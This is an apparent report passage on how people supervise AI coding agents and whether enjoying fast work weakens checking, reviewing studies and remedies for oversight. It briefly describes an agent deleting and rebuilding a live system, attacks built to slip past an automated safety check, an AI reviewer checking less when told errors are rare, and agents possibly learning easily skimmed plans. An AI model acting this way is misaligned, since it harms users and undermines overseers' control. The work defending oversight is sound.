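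One account goes against the hypothesis. In *I Have Unlimited Execution Now. My Attention Ran Out First*, Jozefiak (2026) describes months of running agents, with more than 50 threads open on some days. He loved it and found it "really satisfying", but he says he still tested the results, checked their quality and approved them himself. The checking was part of what wore him out. He doesn't report how many errors he missed.

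These are anecdotes, and journalists writing about addiction are unlikely to feature developers who use agents moderately and stop work on time. The medical terms are also used loosely. Tom Dale, whom Willison (2026) quotes on his blog, says he is seeing "near-manic episodes" and compulsive use of agents among software engineers, but he is reporting conversations rather than diagnoses. There is somewhat stronger evidence that developers work longer hours. LeadDev reports that the analytics firm Multitudes followed more than 500 developers and found that those using AI tools submitted 19.6% more code outside their usual schedules. However, people work late for many reasons, and the increase could come from deadlines rather than compulsion.

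### How employees gave up their own pauses

Aruna Ranganathan, who had studied the private game Indian garment workers played against their output counter, later examined AI use with Xingqi Maggie Ye, a doctoral student at UC Berkeley. For eight months, Ye regularly visited an American technology company with 200 employees, watching people work and attending their meetings. She also interviewed more than 40 employees, she told Counts for the university's business school. The interviewees worked in engineering, product, design, research and operations, according to Fortune (2026). Ranganathan and Ye published early findings in *Harvard Business Review* in 2026.

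They found that AI made work more intense, often without anyone asking for it. Employees took on tasks that someone else would once have done, or that nobody would have attempted. They worked on several things at once, and some ran more than one agent. Because starting a task was so easy, they also sent prompts during lunch, before meetings and in the evening. Some gave an agent a job just before leaving their desks so it would work while they were away.

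During slack time, such as a pause before a meeting, a developer might remember an odd result and go back to it. On the capacity route, the pace of the system takes that time away. At this company, employees gave it up themselves, partly because starting new work was exciting. Under the satisfaction hypothesis, people first lose slack and then find keeping up rewarding, but here the reward seems to have contributed to the loss of slack.

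Ye was most surprised by how much people's answers depended on what she asked them about. When they talked about moments of prompting and experimenting, they described momentum and a sense of being able to do more. When they reflected on their work as a whole, some said they felt busier, more stretched and less able to switch off. Researchers will therefore get different results if they measure enjoyment during the work than if they measure it at the end of the week. The satisfaction hypothesis is about enjoyment during the work.

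Ye warns that constant switching and too little recovery can impair judgement and lead to more errors. That is a reasonable concern, but she and Ranganathan have not reported how many errors employees made or caught. Their work is still in progress and covers one company.

### Excited people get tired too

Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,488 full-time workers at large American companies for *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*. Of those who used AI, 14% said they had experienced mental fatigue from using or overseeing it too much. ITPro reports that the rate was 26% in marketing, 18% in software development and about 9% among managers and leaders. According to Jozefiak's summary, people who did a lot of AI oversight reported 12% more mental fatigue.

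Boston Consulting Group produced the survey with a co-author from the University of California, Riverside, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026). The consultancy advises companies on adopting AI, so it may benefit if they conclude that they need help doing it well. The researchers asked whether people had ever had mental fatigue that "results from excessive use" of AI, beyond their cognitive capacity. Respondents therefore had to judge for themselves whether AI had caused their fatigue, and a single episode was enough for them to answer yes.

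According to Axios, the people most at risk of fatigue used several AI tools or oversaw several agents, and they tended to be early adopters and those most excited about the technology. If enthusiasts are also the most tired, they might check less than other people purely because of fatigue. A study that found less checking among those who enjoyed agents most would have to rule this out, for instance by testing people early in the day.

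### Feeling faster and being faster

Thomas also cites a trial in which developers misjudged their own speed. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation METR asked 16 experienced developers to list real tasks from projects they knew well. They then decided at random whether the developers could use AI on each of the 246 tasks. Afterwards, the developers believed that AI had cut their time by 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer with it.

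Thomas takes this as a sign that people in dark flow can no longer judge their productivity or the quality of their work. The trial supports the point about productivity, at least for these developers and the AI tools of early 2025. It doesn't show that they checked less. Some of the extra time may even have gone into checking, since their projects had very high standards and another developer typically reviewed the result. Their error also needn't have come from dark flow, though enjoyment could have contributed, since Roy found that the hours went faster on piecework.

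METR's later results make the slowdown a poor guide to the present. In August 2025, it began a second trial with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first. METR (2026) reported these estimates:

| Developers | Change in time per task when AI was allowed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
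| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the newer intervals include zero change, and METR considers the data unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Those were probably the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time. METR thinks developers were probably gaining more from AI by early 2026 than a year before, but that its data are only very weak evidence of how much more.

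One developer from the first trial hesitated to join the second, explaining, "I really like using AI!" Studies of enjoyment face the same recruiting problem, because the people who enjoy agents most are the least willing to work without them.

People's own estimates remain doubtful. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

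But there have also been real gains. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster. Those with Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with an older model, Opus 4.6, had achieved in eight. Nobody in the pilot worked without AI, so it doesn't directly test the first trial's finding, but it does make a developer's feeling of speed harder to dismiss as an illusion. The satisfaction hypothesis doesn't depend on an illusion, because a developer can be right that she is working fast and still fail to look at what she approves.

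### What the hypothesis predicts that its rivals don't

Suppose two developers supervise the same AI system. They have the same number of items to review, the same time to review them, and equal skill, rest and trust in the system, but one enjoys the pace more. The satisfaction hypothesis predicts that she will check less and miss more errors. If lack of time, trust or tiredness fully explained weak checking, both developers should check equally well.

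It is particularly important to control for trust when testing whether enjoyment reduces checking. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged AI answers, 70% of which were correct, and those who trusted the AI more also accepted more of its answers (a fairly strong correlation of 0.57). A developer who enjoys working with an agent probably trusts it more as well, so researchers who measured only enjoyment could easily mistake the effect of trust for an effect of enjoyment.

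Even a study that held all this equal could find the predicted pattern only because checking had made the work less enjoyable. Suppose one developer opens the files and finds four bugs, while the other approves everything and finds none. The first will probably report enjoying the morning less. The developer who checked less would then report more enjoyment, as the hypothesis predicts, even if enjoyment had no effect on checking. Researchers could avoid this problem by changing how enjoyable the work is for a randomly chosen half of the participants.

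Holding workload equal also has a drawback, because enjoyment may affect checking mainly by changing the workload. Suppose each agent produces ten items an hour for review. A developer who loves the pace runs five agents and has 72 seconds per item, while a colleague who is indifferent to it runs two and has three minutes. If researchers gave each of them two agents, the two developers might check equally well. That result wouldn't show that enjoyment is harmless, since enjoyment is why the first developer normally has only 72 seconds. Ranganathan and Ye's observations make this effect quite plausible.

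So the hypothesis needs two tests. In one, researchers would set the number of agents to see whether enjoyment makes people less inclined to check the agents' work. In the other, participants would choose the number, to see whether enjoyment leads them to take on more than they can check. METR's pilot would be a good starting point for the first test because everyone had the same task and the same amount of time. Both groups also used AI, so AI enthusiasts had less reason to avoid the study. Researchers would need to plant errors and find a way to vary how enjoyable the work was.

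### Studies that come close

No published study appears to have compared how much people enjoy the pace of agent work with how well they check it. One may exist, since researchers in several fields study parts of this question using different terms.

The closest evidence is a survey of 162 vibe coders in *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026), which asked whether the work felt fun and how often they checked the code. A third were professional developers, a third were novices and a third weren't developers. The median answer on fun was 4 out of 5 in all three groups, but the groups differed in how often they checked. About 45% of the professionals said they always checked AI-written code before using it, and the only participants who said they never did were non-developers.

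Differences in fun therefore can't explain why professionals said they checked more often than non-developers. Time spent coding without AI was a better predictor. Fun could still matter within a group, but Fawzy and colleagues set out to compare people by experience rather than by how much fun they had. Their data might show whether the professionals who enjoyed vibe coding most also checked least. Even then, the question about fun covered vibe coding as a whole rather than its pace, and people may overestimate how carefully they check.

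An earlier review by the same researchers, *Vibe Coding in Practice* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2025), seems to support the hypothesis more directly. The researchers collected 518 accounts of vibe coding from blogs, forums and articles, and found that people often described "instant success and flow" and often skipped testing. However, they deliberately left out experienced developers who reviewed their code critically, so the review can't show whether careful developers experience flow just as often.

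Studies of chatbots offer some indirect support. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who could check a chatbot's answers agreed more often with a warm chatbot than with a less warm one, specifically when it was wrong. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites an experiment in which people found an AI search tool more satisfying even when it led them to less accurate decisions. Pleasant tools can go with worse judgement, but friendliness is different from speed, and it could affect judgement through trust rather than enjoyment.

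*Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) tests an AI tool for reviewing research papers. After a short session, 22 of 63 users said they highly trusted summaries they hadn't checked. The researchers suggest that a fluent, responsive assistant may make people feel less need to check. They say their results are consistent with this but aren't evidence for it, because they didn't compare different ways of asking users to check.

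### Why engaged supervisors might check more

Enjoyment could also improve checking. A developer absorbed in building something may care more about whether it works, and may notice oddities that a bored colleague would miss.

In *Good Vibrations?* (2025), a qualitative study of vibe coders, planning before prompting supported flow by giving people clear goals, and asking the AI to log its changes supported it by giving them clear feedback. A plan and a log also make it easier to see when an agent has strayed. But while some of the vibe coders recommended reading the code itself, others thought that defeated the purpose of vibe coding.

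Checking may also depend less on mood than the hypothesis assumes. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) raises the possibility that people check chatbots' answers routinely, whether or not they trust them. A developer who habitually runs her own tests might do so even on a thrilling day. Jozefiak's final check seems to be such a habit.

Company data suggest that fast agent work doesn't always reduce review. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) analysed 300 million work events from 718 firms that had adopted AI tools at different times. After firms adopted coding agents, reviews of new code took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. In the study by Gao and others, by contrast, AI-assisted changes received fewer comments and went through faster.

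More comments could mean that reviewers became more careful, that the code got worse, or both. The data also mostly cover code review, a later check usually done by a colleague who didn't have the enjoyment of producing the code. That colleague could review the code thoroughly even if the developer enjoyed running her agents and barely looked at what they wrote.

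## Ways to protect the time and will to question

Companies have to decide how people will supervise AI before researchers know whether enjoying the pace makes those people check less. A fast system can lead to missed errors in several ways, and different remedies address different ones, so the best remedy depends on where oversight is weak.

### Slack: buffers, limits and quota laws

Volvo gave car workers unusual control over their pace at its Kalmar plant in Sweden, which opened in 1974. Each car moved on its own carrier, which workers could stop, instead of on a conveyor. Cars could wait in buffer zones between the teams. Each team had to finish a certain number of doors, brake systems or interiors a day, but otherwise set its own pace.

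Pehr Gyllenhammar, then head of Volvo, wrote in 1977 that team members at its Kalmar plant felt free to take a break once they had filled their buffers. They often used this time to double-check their work or make small adjustments, according to an extract from his book published by Oregon State University. Unlike Roy's workmates, who also won free time by working fast, a Kalmar team was responsible for a whole door or brake system, which may have given its members more reason to recheck their work. However, Gyllenhammar had helped conceive the plant, and he says only that they did this "often", without giving a count.

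Buffers take up floor space in a car factory and tie up money in unfinished cars. A list of finished agent work takes up no space, so its main drawback is delay. The remedy fails if the company raises the daily number until nobody can get ahead, or if a developer uses the time she gains to start another agent.

Sandberg (1995), in *Enriching Production*, links Kalmar's closure in 1994 to rising unemployment, new management at Volvo and the spread of "lean production", which treats stock waiting between work stations as waste. Poor checking caused by buffers was not the reason. By the time the plant closed, its assembly workers had taken over some quality control and repairs.

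A company can also limit how many items each reviewer receives. If it cuts utilisation from 98% to 80%, a reviewer who stops for three minutes to investigate something is back on pace after 15 minutes instead of 150. The company needs 22.5% more reviewers to handle the same load (98/80 = 1.225). Even then, reviewers may keep to their old speed out of habit. If the company doesn't hire, the surplus items may go through unreviewed.

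California's warehouse quota law, Assembly Bill 701, took effect in 2022. It requires large warehouse employers to tell workers their quotas in writing, and it bars quotas that keep people from taking meal and rest breaks, using the bathroom or following safety rules. In 2024, the state's labour commissioner fined Amazon about $5.9 million for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon replied that it had no fixed quotas. Managers can still set a pace without writing down a number if they compare workers with one another.

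A similar law for reviewers would at least let them see and contest their targets. But the California rules protect workers' health, and a target of 21 seconds per video could satisfy all of them. To protect oversight, a law would have to specify how long a proper review takes, which varies by item. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act doesn't specify review times.

### Authority: the right to stop the line

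At Toyota, an assembly worker who notices a defect can pull a cord. A team leader comes to help, and the line stops only if they can't solve the problem before the car leaves that section. The worker therefore doesn't have to be sure that something is wrong, or deal with it alone while the next car approaches. In the American car plant that Walker and Guest studied, a man who had trouble with a job had no such help.

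This arrangement doesn't require a slow pace. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Point/Counterpoint* compares Volvo's Uddevalla plant, where small teams built complete cars in work cycles of 1.5 to 3.5 hours, with NUMMI, a California plant run by Toyota, where workers on a conventional line had sixty-second cycles. NUMMI strictly standardised its work but relied heavily on workers' suggestions to set the standards. So people can have a say in fast work without controlling its speed, though the comparison doesn't show how many defects workers caught.

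Workers are unlikely to use the cord if a manager blames them for each stop or if help comes late. They probably also need to see that stopping does some good. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of tutors who reviewed conversations with an AI system, found that the tutors had a fair amount of autonomy but weren't sure their interventions mattered. Changes to the interface improved other parts of the job but didn't resolve this doubt, because nothing connected what the tutors did to how the system later behaved.

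The developer with the 240 permission prompts can already pause the work, since her agent waits whenever she does. A content moderator would gain more from a way to pause. For example, she could send a doubtful post to a colleague while the software stopped her clock. The platform would pay for the second opinion and the delay. If managers treated every referral as a sign of weakness, moderators would soon stop making them.

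### Reward: scores for catching errors

A reviewer who gets credit only for cleared items has no reason to check a doubtful one except her own concern about errors. In the earlier example, a three-minute check means clearing three fewer items. It is worth making if p(k + m) > 3, where p is the chance of an error, k is the credit for catching one, and m is how much she values catching it apart from the credit, with k and m measured in cleared items. If m is 6 and k is zero, she investigates only when the chance of an error is above 50%. If the company sets k at 24, she investigates when it is above 10%, because her enjoyment of a high score now also gives her a reason to check.

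The company can't give credit for catching errors it doesn't know about, but it can plant some. Airport security software inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags and tells the screener whether she caught them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends doing the same with AI agents' output. If a supervisor misses a planted error, the company could give her a break, different work or more training.

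A reviewer can also learn within seconds that she missed a planted error, which makes catching errors more like the activities in which people experience flow. Feedback also seemed to help the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me*. Planting errors makes them more frequent, and the factory inspectors caught a larger share of faults when faults were common.

Automated reviewers may need the same treatment. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model checked financial briefs written by another AI. The true error rate was 30%, but when the researchers told the model it was 3%, it looked up about seven fewer figures per brief.

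The results depend heavily on which errors a company plants. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the planted ratings that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four. A company that plants only obvious errors will get a reassuring catch rate but learn little about how often its reviewers catch subtle ones.

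The number is also noisy. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors in the long run and sees ten planted ones a week will typically catch between seven and nine, so one week's result isn't enough to identify a careless reviewer. Someone also has to remove the planted errors before they reach a customer.

Any of these measures could become another game:

| What the company rewards | How to score well without checking well |
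|---|---|
| Items cleared | Glance at each item and approve it |
| Time spent per item | Leave the item open and do something else |
| Questions raised | Question harmless items that are quick to settle |
| Errors found | Report trivial errors and skip the slow, serious ones |
| Planted errors caught | Learn what planted errors look like |

Companies can make this last form of gaming harder by basing planted errors on real past failures and changing them often. They should also count false alarms, because otherwise a reviewer could catch every planted error by objecting to everything. Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish between how careful people think they were, what they visibly did to check, and whether they resolved the defect. Only whether they resolved the defect shows that a bonus went to someone who had protected the customer.

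### Attention: making people think first

Cognitive forcing functions are features that make people think before they see or accept a system's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such features with 199 online participants, who looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Depending on the design, participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, clicked to see it, or waited 30 seconds for it.

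When the AI was wrong, participants without its help found the right ingredient 49% of the time. Those who immediately saw its suggestion and an explanation found it only 8% of the time. Participants using the forcing designs found it 27% of the time, so forcing recovered a little under half of the lost accuracy. Over all the questions, though, the forcing designs did no better than the simple ones, probably because participants also turned down some good advice.

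Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the simple ones, at 2.95 out of 5 on average compared with 2.64. They also liked them slightly less, but that difference wasn't statistically significant, and no single forcing design was significantly less popular than the others. Participants who liked their system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. This fits the satisfaction hypothesis, although participants rated how much they liked the system rather than its pace. Trust could also explain it, since people who trusted the AI more did worse too.

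Later studies have had mixed results. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), researchers reduced misplaced reliance by making people pause and consider the AI's advice at moments of high trust. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI advice about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The designs failed particularly with people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. According to *Who Does What?*, some research has found that forcing can make automation bias worse.

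The type of question also matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI plans and drafts for writing tasks, some with deliberate errors. One group had to identify the plan's assumptions, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. The group that looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans. It did significantly better than the "what if" group, but not significantly better than the group with no questions. Participants still rated the "what if" questions more helpful, so a company that chose questions by user ratings would have picked the less effective kind.

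Requiring people to think for themselves may work best before the AI has produced anything. In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) asked 398 people to write an essay and then, without AI help, judge eight AI-written passages, half of them flawed. For one group, the AI would write essay text only after they had stated a position and supported it. They spent longer on the essay than people with an ordinary chatbot, but then judged the passages faster and about as accurately. Total time didn't differ significantly between the two groups.

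A forced pause works only if the schedule has spare time for it. If the developer had to wait 30 seconds at each of her 240 prompts, the waits would fill two of her four hours. She would also get used to them, as people do to permission prompts. Some people may enjoy the extra work. In *Drag or Traction* (2026), a study of designers who received deliberately unfinished AI output, some said it felt "like a game", while others felt only that it held them back.

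### Attention: a clearer record of the agent's work

A supervisor might check more if she could find the important part of a long record. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies that tried this, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The AI agent in the studies worked in a web browser and logged its steps with screenshots.

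In the first study, people supervised three tasks at once using the existing log. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent couldn't find a child's ticket price, so it estimated one. Three people noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

The second study tested three summaries of finished work:

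| Summary | Wrong answers that people recognised | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 6.5 minutes |
| Short explanation linked to screenshots | 52% | 6.5 minutes |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 8.7 minutes |

The checklist did best but took longest. Each summary came with different tasks, so part of the gap may reflect how hard the tasks were. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable, which may be why the flowchart did worst.

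In the third study, the researchers compared the log alone with the log plus an improved checklist. People made 48 judgements with each version. They were right 37 times with the checklist and 35 times without it, but the published averages imply that they recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers either way, so the small gain came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers. When they recognised an error, they took 230 seconds with the checklist and 271 without it.

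With the checklist, people's confidence rose more than their accuracy. When they accepted a wrong answer, they rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 with the checklist and 3.6 without it. The sample was small, so the true increase could be close to zero. The researchers suspect the increase came from the green ticks beside requirements the agent had marked as complete, sometimes wrongly. If they are right, a display can save a supervisor time but also remove the doubt that would have led her to use that time to question the work.

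### Volume: leaving routine approvals to software

Supervisors could also check far fewer things. In Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands, the company's automated check stopped far more of them than people did, and it did as well late in a session as early on. Of the 116 commands it missed, the testers caught only six. Asking those testers to approve whatever the software let through would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to only 89.6%.

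Anthropic now runs this check by default in most versions of Claude Code. If the software blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the user goes back to approving actions herself. The company still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Even after Anthropic strengthened the check, it missed 7% of the attacks that Apollo Research, a safety company, had designed to get past it.

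This division of labour fits what people already do, since they reject far more plans than individual commands. A plan also gives them a better chance to see where the work is heading. Tech Policy Press' *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* points out that a series of steps can end in disaster even when a person approved each one. It discusses a thirteen-hour outage that occurred after an agent decided to delete and rebuild a live system.

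*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends matching the amount of human review to an action's impact, with previews or explicit approval for actions like payments and deletions. It also recommends that agents prefer actions people can undo, such as saving a draft or moving a file to a recycle bin. Preferring reversible actions is one of the few remedies that help even when a supervisor is too absorbed to look, because she can still undo them the next day.

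People may not review the remaining decisions carefully. Most of Anthropic's testers missed the dangerous command even early in a session, so showing fewer prompts won't be enough. A prompt should also make the consequence obvious, such as by showing which files the agent is about to delete and whether a backup exists.

Extra work may also use up the time saved. Anthropic reports that, among business customers, people who use the automated check submit about 25% more code changes. Some of them may have been more productive to begin with, but each extra change needs a review. At a company that tracks how long its agents sit idle, supervisors will feel some pressure to use the saved time to run more agents rather than to check the work more closely.

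The main objection to automated approval is that supervisors lose practice. Bainbridge warned in 1983 that operators who rarely intervene become worse at it. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, the most experienced radiologists kept much more of their accuracy than novices when a supposed AI was wrong, so experience does seem to protect people from bad advice. But clicking "approve" 240 times gives a developer little practice in judging code. She would learn more by writing some code without AI each week, or by investigating a few of the agent's actions in depth. Both take time that her employer has to pay for.

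### The case for redesigning the overseer's job

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi take the objection further in their position paper of August 2026. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer": people who supervise AI for long periods lose the attention and skill the job requires. If companies train agents on users' approvals, the agents may learn to write confident plans that are easy to skim, and people will check even less. They present this loop as a possibility, and nobody has yet shown that it happens. They also warn that satisfying interactions can weaken the scepticism that oversight needs, which comes close to the satisfaction hypothesis.

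They ask developers to build in friction, group related actions for review and add automated checks. They ask employers to provide training, breaks and rotation, monitor the quality of oversight, and stop rewarding volume. They believe no single measure is enough.

The evidence supports some of these recommendations much better than others. Automated checks have the largest measured effect, though the figures come from a company that sells the product. Friction has had mixed results in experiments. Breaks and rotation should help tired people, but some testers missed dangerous commands early in a session, before they had much time to get tired.

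Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking whether reviews get shorter while approval rates stay the same. Shorter reviews could mean that attention is fading, but they could equally mean that the reviewer has learned the work. In one test of IBM inspectors, the two most accurate were also the fastest. Checking whether reviewers catch planted errors would distinguish the two cases. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that any such monitoring is a form of surveillance, that employers could use it to judge performance, and that people may start changing how they work to score well on it.

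Their proposal to separate roles most directly addresses the wish to check. They argue that an overseer shouldn't benefit from the output she approves, because benefiting gives her a reason not to intervene. A developer supervising her own agents benefits from every approval, whether through a finished feature or just the pleasure of working fast. A colleague who reviews the result doesn't get that pleasure from approving it.

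No experiment has tested whether such a colleague catches more of an agent's errors. Separation also works only if the company employs enough reviewers. If there are too few, developers may come to resent the wait, as the machine operators at Allied did.
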